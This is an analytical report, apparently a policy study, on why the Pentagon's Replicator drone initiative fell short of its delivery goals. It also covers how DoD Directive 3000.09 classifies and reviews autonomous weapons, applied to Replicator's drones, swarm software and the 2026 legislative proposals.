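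Slow production is also a likely cause, although the evidence covers only a few makers. Kumar recalled that the Switchblade, one of the more mature systems, was "still being produced in the single digits" when Replicator chose it, though she did not say over what period. Hicks and Sherman point out that AeroVironment, only one of several suppliers, told investors in March 2025 that high winds and wildfires in southern California had shut down some of its manufacturing and logistics. By contrast, BlackSea was building dozens of boats a month by August, according to Jeans.

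A general shortage of parts is a less convincing explanation. Allen said the United States had a lot of work to do on its battery supply, because companies in China and Malaysia process most of the critical minerals in batteries. But Kumar said that Replicator's quantities, though ambitious, "didn't really stress test" the supply chains. If she is right, starting up particular factories was more of a problem than finding enough materials for all of them.

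Even manufacturers that were ready to produce had little time. In October 2023 Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House hearing that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting such a timetable except in very limited circumstances. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget about six months late, when seven of Replicator's 24 months had passed. Some companies won contracts only in the summer or autumn of 2024. Industry sources told The Washington Times that getting from contract to fielding in the time allowed was difficult, if not impossible, under the existing rules.

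The importance of price depends on the machine. The Wall Street Journal put the Switchblade 600 at around $100,000. At that price, 2,000 of them cost:

2,000 × $100,000 = $200 million

That is a fifth of Replicator's planned $1 billion, so the Switchblade's price alone would not have prevented the Pentagon from buying thousands of drones. Responsible Statecraft compared the Switchblade with Ukrainian drones that cost as little as $300, but AeroVironment says its weapon can destroy much larger targets, such as air-defence systems. A fairer comparison would be the cost of destroying the same target with each.

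High prices probably limited the number of boats, though the Pentagon has not disclosed what it paid for them. Jeans reported that the autonomous boats the United States wanted could cost up to a few million dollars each, while Ukraine paid close to $250,000 for boats that were mainly remote-controlled. At $2 million a boat, Replicator's whole budget would buy only 500. At a July 2025 meeting, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg questioned whether some of the Navy's uncrewed boats were cost-effective, according to three people briefed on the meeting.

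The mishaps in California are weak evidence about the cause of the shortfall. Most happened in July and August, after Allen had left, so they can't explain why makers had delivered only hundreds of machines by then. Earlier faults may have held up deliveries. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that some platforms needed a lot of work before they could operate autonomously, but they did not say how many deliveries this delayed.

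Software limited the drones' ability to work together more than the number delivered, because a maker can deliver a Switchblade that works with its own control station before any common system exists. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had struggled to find a program that could control large numbers of drones from different companies. The work had started late, and Allen said his team had to spend about six months collecting test results and other data from across the department before developers could use them to build autonomous systems. In August 2025 Berger said that the military could at least imagine swarms of similar aircraft, but could not yet get machines in the air, on the water and underwater to work together.

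Several former officials blamed politics. One told The Washington Times that the Trump administration saw Replicator as "an extremely low priority" when it took office. Another said that DIU had to buy drones itself because the services were buying fewer during the transition. Hegseth's praise in June doesn't disprove this, since officials can praise a programme without buying its drones. But both former officials were anonymous, and people who ran the programme until January 2025 have an obvious reason to place the failure after that date. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) pointed instead to the lack of a permanent home and steady funding, problems that began under Hicks.

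Hicks's assurance in January and Allen's count are both plausible if the schedule left most deliveries for the last few months. Such a schedule is reasonable for new factories, which build slowly at first, but it leaves little time to recover from a fire, a change of government or a faulty launch tube. The public evidence isn't enough to determine how much each of these mattered, but it suggests that Replicator had very little slack.

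### What the auditors found

The Pentagon's inspector general has finished the evaluation it announced in July 2024, but the findings are secret. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) is listed on the office's website with the date September 2, but the office has not released even a redacted version. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the evaluation as ongoing, which was out of date.

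The report's full title suggests a narrow scope. It evaluated whether the machines in tranche 1.1 suited the needs of American forces in the Pacific, so it may not count deliveries or cover the software and drones of tranche 1.2. An honest evaluation would have to discuss war plans and the weaknesses of particular weapons, so the report's secrecy does not imply that its findings were bad. But the secrecy prevents the public from using the only official evaluation known to have examined whether the Pentagon had chosen the right machines.

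In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed a review of Replicator by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, as something lawmakers could order. From January to June 2026, after Replicator's deadline, the GAO conducted an audit of the Pentagon as a whole. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported the GAO's warning that the Pentagon was speeding up faster than its independent testing office, which checks whether weapons work before troops receive them, could keep pace.

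The warning is still relevant, because The Wall Street Journal's sources said that DIU had not rigorously tested Replicator's machines and software before buying them. Buying before testing can save months if the design is sound, but otherwise the military ends up with hundreds of drones with the same fault.

### The case for Replicator as reform

Replicator's defenders say that its two-year deadline was meant to force the Pentagon to remove obstacles, and that the changes will produce far more drones than the programme itself could buy. On this view, falling a few thousand drones short in 2025 matters little if the military can order tens of thousands later. This is a stronger argument than that the programme nearly met its target.

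Kumar gave the clearest account of how this was supposed to work. Earlier reformers had mapped dozens of problems and tried to fix them all at once. Replicator gave officials one concrete job, and they had to solve whatever stood in the way. For example, many small suppliers lacked adequate cybersecurity, so the department created a process to help them. Officials also learned to write secrecy rules for a weapon while it was still in development. Both changes could save time on the next project, though a count of drones doesn't reflect them.

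Allen thought the most important results were at sea. He said Replicator had given the Navy a mandate to change how it bought uncrewed boats, and that the Navy would probably have the world's largest fleet of them by the late 2020s. He also said the programme had given many units their first modern drones. In his view, the services were now comfortable using DIU's faster competitions and buying from start-ups, and could run perhaps five or six similar efforts themselves.

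Congress's spending and support from a senior Republican offer some evidence that Replicator helped make the case for buying drones in bulk. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the July 2025 spending law put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding the kinds of weapons Replicator had bought, though this is their own reading of the budget lines and they expect no official confirmation. Replicator began under a Democratic administration, but Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, described it in April 2025 as "an opening move" and called for $5 billion a year.

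Later purchase plans were much larger than Replicator's. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of one competition. That is about 30 times 2,000, the minimum implied by Replicator's goal of "multiple thousands". Because the figure is for planned purchases, it shows demand rather than how many drones were delivered or fielded.

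It is also hard to know how much of this growth Replicator caused. Russia's war in Ukraine would have increased demand for drones anyway, and many drone makers said in 2023 that they were expanding for other reasons. Kumar's remark about supply chains weakens the claim that Replicator built up industrial capacity. Its orders never strained the suppliers, so the Pentagon can't have learned much about whether they could produce hundreds of thousands of drones. Replicator's achievement was probably the smaller one of helping individual companies, some of which got their first military contract through it.

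The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) in November that Replicator had not served as a template for Hegseth's changes to the buying system, and called it "one of many case studies" of how the department used to go around its own rules. The administration had political reasons to avoid crediting its predecessor. Doug Beck, who ran DIU until he resigned in August 2025, saw Hegseth's plans as taking the same transformation "to the next level", and The Wall Street Journal reported that other Pentagon efforts were using Replicator's approach. Both programmes plainly favour speed and large quantities, but it is less clear that one led to the other.

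Hicks had intended the procedure to outlast the people who invented it. But by November 2025 the steering group she had created to push decisions through appeared to have been sidelined, according to The Washington Times. Kumar and Allen had both warned that the method depended on attention from senior leaders, and Allen doubted that a deputy secretary could personally oversee fifty such programmes. Gates's purchase of armoured trucks had depended on the same kind of attention, and that way of buying did not last.

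## How Directive 3000.09 classifies and reviews weapons

Allen expected Pentagon policy to keep requiring human judgment over the use of force. That policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued on November 21, 2012, and replaced with a longer version on January 25, 2023. Hicks approved the new version seven months before she announced Replicator. The directive is an internal rule that binds only the department, which can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

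Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, and requires senior officials to approve some of the weapons that select their own targets. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has switched it on, "can select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group to attack, so a missile that steers itself towards an aircraft the pilot has chosen does not select its target. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists published at the time, ended with "a human operator". The 2023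 version drops "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is much the same.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. An attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to impact.

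Much depends on what counts as a specific target group. The directive defines it as "a discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class of target does not qualify, and neither does a particular model of tank. Here is how the definitions would apply to one loitering munition given three different orders, the last of them with and without a supervising operator:

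| Order | Operator's part after launch | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the tank marked on the screen | None | Semi-autonomous |
| Destroy the column of five tanks seen on this road | None | Semi-autonomous, since the column is a specific target group |
| Destroy any tank of this model inside this area | None | Autonomous |
| Destroy any tank of this model inside this area | Watches and can call off the attack | Operator-supervised autonomous |

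The munition in the first two cases is semi-autonomous because a person has already chosen what it will hit, even though nobody has to watch it fly. The last case is an autonomous weapon despite having a person watching throughout.

The definitions are harder to apply when the target changes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a swarm sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether drones that then search the area for individual tanks are pursuing the group the commander selected or choosing new targets of the same type. The glossary is clear enough that a specific target group cannot be a general class, although the article suggests that the Pentagon has left open whether a category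 as broad as "any armored vehicle" could qualify.

Some older guided missiles raise a similar difficulty because they start looking for a target only after launch and will home in on whatever their sensor finds. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if troops follow tactics that maximize the chance that the sensor will see only the selected targets. So such a missile's classification depends partly on how well its crew aims and times the shot.

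A weapon's classification can also depend on what the military intends. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select targets, but semi-autonomous if the military "intended" it to attack only what an operator selects, so some weapons fit both descriptions. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones, one version of which the Pentagon chose for Replicator, can recognise and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. To deal with this overlap, the directive lets a weapon avoid the senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which the military intends it to work autonomously. If commanders want to use or modify such a weapon in a way that needs approval, they must get that approval first.

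### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

The directive's best-known requirement is that both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each strike, because then no autonomous weapon could comply and the procedure for approving them would be pointless.

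Public statements are often imprecise about what the directive requires. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, a person "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve an attack before it happens.

A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target before launch. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. A drone sent to attack ships in a certain bay before noon should not follow one up the coast in the afternoon. If it cannot finish within its limits and jamming blocks contact with the operator, it must break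 off the attack.

The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on what the weapon is doing and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It does not set a maximum number of weapons per operator or a minimum time for considering a target.

### Which weapons need a senior review

An official first checks whether Directive 3000.09 covers the system. The directive excludes unarmed craft, however autonomous, so an unarmed scout drone needs no approval under it. It also excludes cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

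If the system is a weapon that the directive covers, the official looks at who selects the target and what the weapon is for. Four categories are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
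- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, where "non-kinetic" means without physically striking it.

The two defensive exemptions apply only to weapons that attack "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. A typical example is a ship's gun that automatically shoots at incoming missiles, which carry no crew and arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each shot. The restriction protects people less in other cases, because a boat counts as equipment even when it has a crew. The exemption for defending uncrewed craft is also looser than the one for defending people, since it does not require a fast or massive attack.

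An exempt weapon still has to go through ordinary testing and legal review. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that Pentagon buying rules require officials to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption. They should do so before development and again before fielding. Auditors can check this documentation, but the directive does not require the department to publish it.

An armed drone that searches an area and attacks vehicles it selects itself fits none of these exemptions, so it needs a senior review unless an earlier approval covers it.

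### The two approvals

Three officials must approve the weapon before "formal development": the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The armed service or agency responsible for the weapon submits the request. A working group of officials, including lawyers, testers and AI specialists, supports the review and can advise on whether a weapon needs one.

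Formal development of a major programme starts at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product for production. For other projects, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. A laboratory or company can therefore build and test an autonomous prototype before the first approval.

"Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, however the Pentagon acquired it, including through a prototype project. A service therefore cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype and then sending it to war, though it may use a prototype in tests and exercises.

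The evidence that the reviewers need changes between the two stages:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, tactics and training allow for it |
| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target | Operators can use the weapon with appropriate care and within the law of war |
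| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | A plan for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Realistic test results, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

Reviewers base the first approval largely on designs and plans. The second is more demanding because they need results, but by then the department may have spent years and a lot of money on the weapon.

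Neither stage has a numerical pass mark. Tests must meet a standard that fits "the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", which is the directive's term for an attack on people or things that the commander did not mean to hit. The glossary adds that the aim is to reduce such attacks to "acceptable levels", since a weapon that never fired would be perfectly safe and useless. A small calculation shows why the missing number matters. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong thing once in every 100 uses, and testers try it 30 times. The chance that they see no mistake at all is:

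0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

A weapon with that fault would pass all 30 tests three times out of four. The directive leaves reviewers to decide whether 30 tests are enough, which depends on how many of the weapons the military plans to use and what is near the targets.

### Modified weapons and urgent need

Software can change a weapon's behaviour long after the Pentagon has approved it. The directive requires a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" and it therefore falls outside the original approval. Turning an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one also requires both reviews, unless the result is exempt.

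Suppose the reviewers approve a drone for attacking warships on the open sea. An update that improves its fuel use would probably not need a new review. A version for use in a busy harbour almost certainly would, because the environment and the risk to bystanders would be different. A retrained image recogniser that looks for the same ships with different software falls somewhere between these cases. The directive does not define "substantially". A service would presumably be the first to judge whether its own update needed a new review, since the services submit weapons for review and the working group advises them when they ask. Even an update that does not go through senior review needs new testing to confirm that the weapon's main safety features still work.

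In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. Hicks held that post when she launched Replicator. The directive does not define an urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts, which makes this its broadest exception. But the waiver covers only the senior approvals and their accompanying checks. The separate requirements for testing, a legal review by the service and compliance with the law of war remain in force.

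Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, under a provision of the fiscal 2026 defence act reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, and it may include a classified annex. Lawmakers can therefore object to a waiver, but perhaps only after troops have used the weapon.

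### Loose wording and secret decisions

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that attack without meaningful human control, considers the directive too weak because of its loose standard of human judgment and its waiver. The American government has defended the loose standard as deliberate. Its mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances in which a weapon operates, according to Just Security.

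A flexible standard is sensible because a gun defending a ship from missiles and a drone hunting vehicles near a town need different kinds of supervision. One fixed rule would be too strict for the gun or too lax for the drone. The alternative phrase "meaningful human control" is equally ambiguous, according to Just Security. But people learn what a flexible standard means from the cases in which officials apply it, and the Pentagon keeps those cases secret.

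Two months after the Replicator announcement, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review process, or when. Secrecy about what a weapon can recognise is easy to justify, because an enemy might use that information to fool it. It is harder to see why the Pentagon could not publish a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also of no direct statement from the department that it had not. The directive's text does not show whether any have been deployed, because it permits such weapons once the right officials approve them.

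Defenders of the 2023 revision mostly praise it for making the procedure clearer. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" and said one aim was to help people inside and outside the Pentagon understand the rule in the same way. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense soon afterwards thought the new flow chart and working group would help officials who had found the old process hard to follow, without imposing major new limits. An article in Lawfare likewise argued that the update clarified which weapons needed extra scrutiny. The Pentagon's explanation, posted by DoD ManTech, its manufacturing technology programme, stresses that the senior review is in addition to the testing and oversight that every weapon receives.

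Those advantages help engineers who have to find out whether a design needs approval. Engineers who can't tell may abandon a useful weapon, or build one that should have had a review. The advantages do not address the concerns of critics who think the rule permits too much, and Horowitz did not claim that it was meant to prohibit anything.

More recently, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, has argued that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor reports and chooses targets as a weapon system in its own right. For example, a program at a headquarters might identify a truck as hostile and send its position to an ordinary missile battery, which fires automatically. An official who examined only the missile would find nothing autonomous about it, because the headquarters software chose the target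 and the missile only flies to a set of coordinates. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a general military dictionary and does not explain how to treat such an arrangement.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. As of December 2, 2026, the January 2023 version was still the latest one publicly known. The department may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without publishing it.

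The order came after months of argument over military AI. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Hegseth told the department in January to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. Liang attributes the Senate's new interest in autonomous weapons to unease about the administration's changes to AI policy. Senators have reason to prefer a statute, which the department could not relax on its own as it can its directive.

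The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on June 8 by Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would turn much of the directive into law, often in the same words. It would be stricter in several ways. The first review would come before prototyping, approvals would expire after three years, and weapons already approved or exempted under the directive would have to go through the new process. Personnel would have to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons after deployment and keep a way to switch them off. The bill would also bar the military from using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

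In other respects the bill is more permissive. The under secretary for research and engineering would decide alone before development and only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding. The policy under secretary would no longer have a vote. The exemption for weapons that intercept sudden or massive attacks would no longer be limited to defending bases and crewed craft. The research under secretary could also postpone an updated legal review during a conflict, which the directive's waiver does not allow.

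The bill's monitoring requirement would matter most for drones that lose contact with their operators. The defense secretary could exempt an unmonitored weapon after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, provided that no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. Each committee could thus in effect veto an exemption before the weapon was used, whereas Congress now learns of a waiver up to a month after the Pentagon grants it.

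The Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the bill into its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act. According to Liang, the committee's version would write the existing review process into law and require weapons to allow supervision, intervention and a return to manual control, and to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to maintain a database of failures and near misses. Its independent testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would check that the weapons work. The House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the decisions to the department.

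None of this had become law by the end of July 2026. The Senate committee approved its draft on June 10 by 18 votes to 9, and the House passed its version on July 22 by 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) reported that the Senate bill was stalled at that point.

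## How Replicator was fitted to Directive 3000.09

Hicks signed the current version of Directive 3000.09 before she launched Replicator, but the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applied the directive to the programme. The public evidence consists of a few guarded statements, descriptions of the drones and the directive's text. It suggests that most of the named drones did not need a senior review on their own, but that software for using them in groups could make one necessary.

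### What officials said

In her speech on September 6, 2023, Hicks said that ADA2, the Pentagon's label for Replicator's machines, was "not synonymous" with weapons because such machines had many uses "beyond delivering weapons effects", according to a letter from the American advocacy group Public Citizen (2024). DefenseScoop's *Hicks shares new details on DOD’s vision for Replicator autonomous systems* (2023) also reported that she was comparing ADA2 with weapons in general, but a later DefenseScoop story reported that she was comparing it with "autonomous weapon systems".

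Hicks had said that some of Replicator's machines would not be weapons, which is true of the scout drones, but she had not promised that a person would choose the targets for the armed ones. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment* wrongly described the whole programme, including the scouts, as thousands of "autonomous weapons systems".

Hicks also said that the department had built autonomy into weapons for decades, citing Aegis destroyers and the Phalanx gun. Both can defend ships against fast incoming missiles, and the directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review when they do that job. They are weak precedents for a drone sent out to find targets. Her assurance that humans would remain responsible for the use of force doesn't rule out autonomous weapons, since a commander is responsible for what those do too.

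Public Citizen and 13 other organisations raised a similar objection in March 2024, asking the Pentagon to state that Replicator would not use autonomous weapons. They warned that swarms were especially risky because nobody could predict how autonomous machines would behave in a network. The Pentagon's later announcements of Replicator systems did not settle whether the initiative would use autonomous weapons.

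Officials used to be more open about reviews. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, found no evidence that this had changed by March 2023.

That August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the department had started the review process, but could say little more because the subject was "not unclassified". The expert may have meant that officials were reviewing a particular weapon, or only that they had begun using the new procedure. Hicks did not approve the first Replicator systems until about four months later, so the remark is weak evidence that any of them was reviewed, although a system that later became a candidate could already have been under review.

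A spokesperson said in September 2023 that the department was always checking which reviews its potential systems needed, but could not comment on any particular weapon. In November, according to Bajak, another spokesperson declined to tell the Associated Press whether the department was assessing a fully autonomous lethal weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated that March, noted that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed such weapons. The Service's January 2026 briefing on Replicator still listed consistency with the directive as an issue for Congress. The main text of Hicks and Sherman's history does not mention the directive.

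### How the rule applies to the named drones

The classifications in this table are inferences from public descriptions and the directive's text, not official decisions.

| System | Probable status under the directive | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost-X and C-100 scouts | Outside it, as unarmed craft | Fitting a weapon |
| Switchblade 600 | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Letting it search for targets of a given type |
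| Altius-600 | Semi-autonomous if an operator approves each attack | An intended mode in which it attacks unless the operator stops it |
| Uncrewed boats and Dive-LD | Outside it if unarmed; otherwise unknown | A weapon, and software that selects targets |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | No fielding approval needed while it is only a test bed | Turning it into a weapon for operational use |
| DroneHunter F700 (probably Replicator 2) | Semi-autonomous, or exempt as a supervised defensive weapon | Use away from the bases and crewed craft it defends |

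The Switchblade is the clearest example among the armed systems. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data link, but operators largely piloted them and gave up control only for the final dive. A person had already chosen the target by then, so the weapon was semi-autonomous under the directive even though nobody could steer it in the last seconds. The directive would not have applied if the operator had steered the weapon by hand until impact.

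The Altius is harder to classify because Anduril has described it in two ways. The company marketed it with an "operator on the loop", which usually means that the drone can attack by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under the directive, this is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which is exempt from the two senior reviews only when it is defending something, so an Altius used this way to attack would need both. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator made the final decision on each attack, which would make the drone semi-autonomous and exempt. The company's statements don't show which arrangement the Marine Corps adopted for the version it bought.

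Counter-drone interceptors have the best case for a defensive exemption. Their targets are uncrewed, so they meet the restriction to attacking equipment rather than people. The directive also allows an interceptor to be some distance from the base it protects, as part of a network. But the exemption for bases covers fixed installations with people in them, and only against fast or massive attacks. Replicator 2 was meant to protect concentrations of troops as well as important bases. A battalion spread out in a forest may not count as an installation, and a single slow drone may not count as a fast or massive attack. An operator could avoid both problems by selecting each drone to shoot down, since the interceptor would then be semi-autonomous.

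The table's largest gap is Replicator's low-cost, long-range strike weapons, which the Pentagon kept secret. The military has a stronger reason to let these weapons choose their own targets than it does with a Switchblade, which can fly for 40 minutes. A weapon that flies for hours towards a moving ship may arrive with no link to its operator because of jamming.

### When group software changes the category

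According to the Congressional Research Service, one official told reporters that the software in tranche 1.2 would help machines collaborate "to create lethal effects". This suggests that the software was meant for weapons as well as scouts, but it doesn't show how much the software would decide. A hypothetical example shows why that matters. A unit has 20 loitering munitions, each of them semi-autonomous, and might install any of three programs to use them against eight enemy landing craft crossing a strait.

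One program only plans routes. The operator assigns each munition to a particular target craft, and the software keeps the munitions from colliding and makes them arrive together. The munitions still count as semi-autonomous because a person has selected every target, and the directive allows such weapons to automate the timing of an attack.

A more capable program divides the targets among the munitions. The operator marks the eight craft on a screen, and the software sends two munitions at each and keeps four in reserve. If the first munition sinks its target, the software can send the second to another marked craft. The munitions are still semi-autonomous because the directive lets software rank targets that an operator has already selected.

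The answer is less certain if the operator selects the eight craft as a group. By the time the munitions arrive, the formation has broken up and three similar craft have entered the area from elsewhere. The software now sees 11 vessels and cannot tell which eight the operator meant. If it picks eight at random, the expected number of strikes on vessels that nobody selected is:

8 × (3 ÷ 11) ≈ 2.2

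There are 165 ways to choose eight vessels from 11, so software choosing at random would have a one in 165 chance of picking the original eight. Real software would do better by using each craft's last known position and speed, but it would still be deciding which vessels belonged to the group.

On a strict reading, the "specific target group" is only those eight vessels, and software that can't recognise them has to ask the operator again or break off the attack. On a loose reading, the group is the enemy flotilla, which can include any landing craft found nearby. This comes close to treating a type of vessel as a group, which the directive forbids. Just Security suggests, in its example of the scattered tank formation, that searching for individual tanks would break the link with the commander's original judgment, making it unclear how to hold that commander responsible for an unlawful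 strike.

The directive's rule for homing missiles, which relies on tactics to keep unselected targets out of the sensor's view, suggests a middle position between the two readings. By the same logic, a group of munitions might stay semi-autonomous if its operators keep the search area small, launch soon after the last sighting and avoid waters with other traffic. These measures work in an empty strait but not near a fishing fleet. The directive doesn't give a minimum probability of success, so two careful officials could disagree about whether the same plan qualifies.

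With the third program, the operator marks an area of sea and orders the munitions to attack any landing craft that enters it during the next hour. Because the operator hasn't chosen a particular vessel or group, the munitions and their software form an autonomous weapon. If a person watches the screen and can cancel attacks, the weapon is operator-supervised, but it still needs both senior reviews because it is used to attack rather than defend.

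This change doesn't require especially advanced AI. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and attack enemy radars by detecting their emissions, the only kind of signal it needs to recognise. Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Under the directive, the classification depends on whether a person has selected the particular radar.

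Under the rule on modified weapons, the programs that plan routes and divide up individually marked targets need new tests but no senior review, because they do not turn the munitions into autonomous weapons. The area-search program does, so the department would have to approve the combined program and munitions before formal development and again before fielding, even if it had bought the munitions years earlier. The 2023 update makes this explicit for older equipment, which Kahn says better reflects the cyclical way technology develops.

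Once the department had approved the area search, a modified version would need another pair of reviews only if it differed substantially from the approved one. Adding crewed patrol boats to the target list would probably require new reviews.

The second and third programs might differ only in a menu option that lets an operator select "landing craft" instead of tapping on eight individual craft. The munitions, radios and most of the code would be the same. A unit could try that option in an exercise but could not use it in operations without the second approval or a waiver. This would apply even if the software was officially a prototype, which matters for ACT, Replicator's coordination project, because all of its contracts were for prototypes.

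### Treating the software as the weapon

In the landing-craft example, an official who inspected only the munitions would miss the change, because the group software selects the target. To address this problem, CSIS proposes that the Pentagon regulate targeting software as a weapon in its own right.

CSIS distinguishes autonomy on board the drone, which lets it navigate and recognise objects, from autonomy in the software that directs many drones at once. It argues that officials applying the directive still tend to look for autonomy in the drone. Its proposed definition would cover any "agent" that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is part of a munition or is software that commands one. CSIS sees support for this definition in the White House's June 2026 order to revise the directive, which requires people to be able to monitor and correct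 military AI systems as well as the munitions they direct.

The proposal fits Replicator unusually well because the programme bought drones and coordinating software separately and aimed to connect any approved drone to a common system. If officials review each drone by itself, they may never examine the software that selects targets for all of them. An error in that software could also affect every type of munition connected to it, whereas a fault in one company's seeker affects only that company's drones.

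The present directive may already be broad enough. CSIS points out that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a person does rather than what the machine is made of, so an official could treat the munitions and their group software as one weapon system and send it all for review. But the directive also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and clearer wording would stop a supplier from arguing that its product is ordinary command software.

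The CSIS proposal could also cover too much, because it would apply the directive to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This could include a program that plans ammunition deliveries or ranks intelligence reports. Senior officials could not review every update to such programs, and trying would leave them less time to review the ones that select targets. The narrower part of the definition, which covers software that selects and attacks targets without further intervention, is more workable.

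Even that version would miss one likely use of group software. A program might propose 50 targets for an officer to approve as a single list. The directive allows software to point out possible targets as long as the operator keeps control of the selection, so the munitions would count as semi-autonomous even if the officer had only seconds to consider each target. Just Security raises a similar problem with AI systems that draft plans for commanders, saying it is unclear which of the Pentagon's categories they would fall under. The legal category doesn't show how long people spend on a list or how often they reject a target, so reviewers would have to examine both.

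### Testing against a two-year deadline

Replicator's schedule left little time for any weapon that needed a review. Troops received the first machines only about five months after Hicks approved them. By August 2024 the military was operating Replicator systems "in real time in multiple regions of the world", according to Hicks in Defense Daily's *First Units Using Initial Replicator Systems Now* (2024). If any of those systems were autonomous weapons in operational use, the department should already have had realistic test results and the second approval, but it could have waited for both if the units were only training or experimenting.

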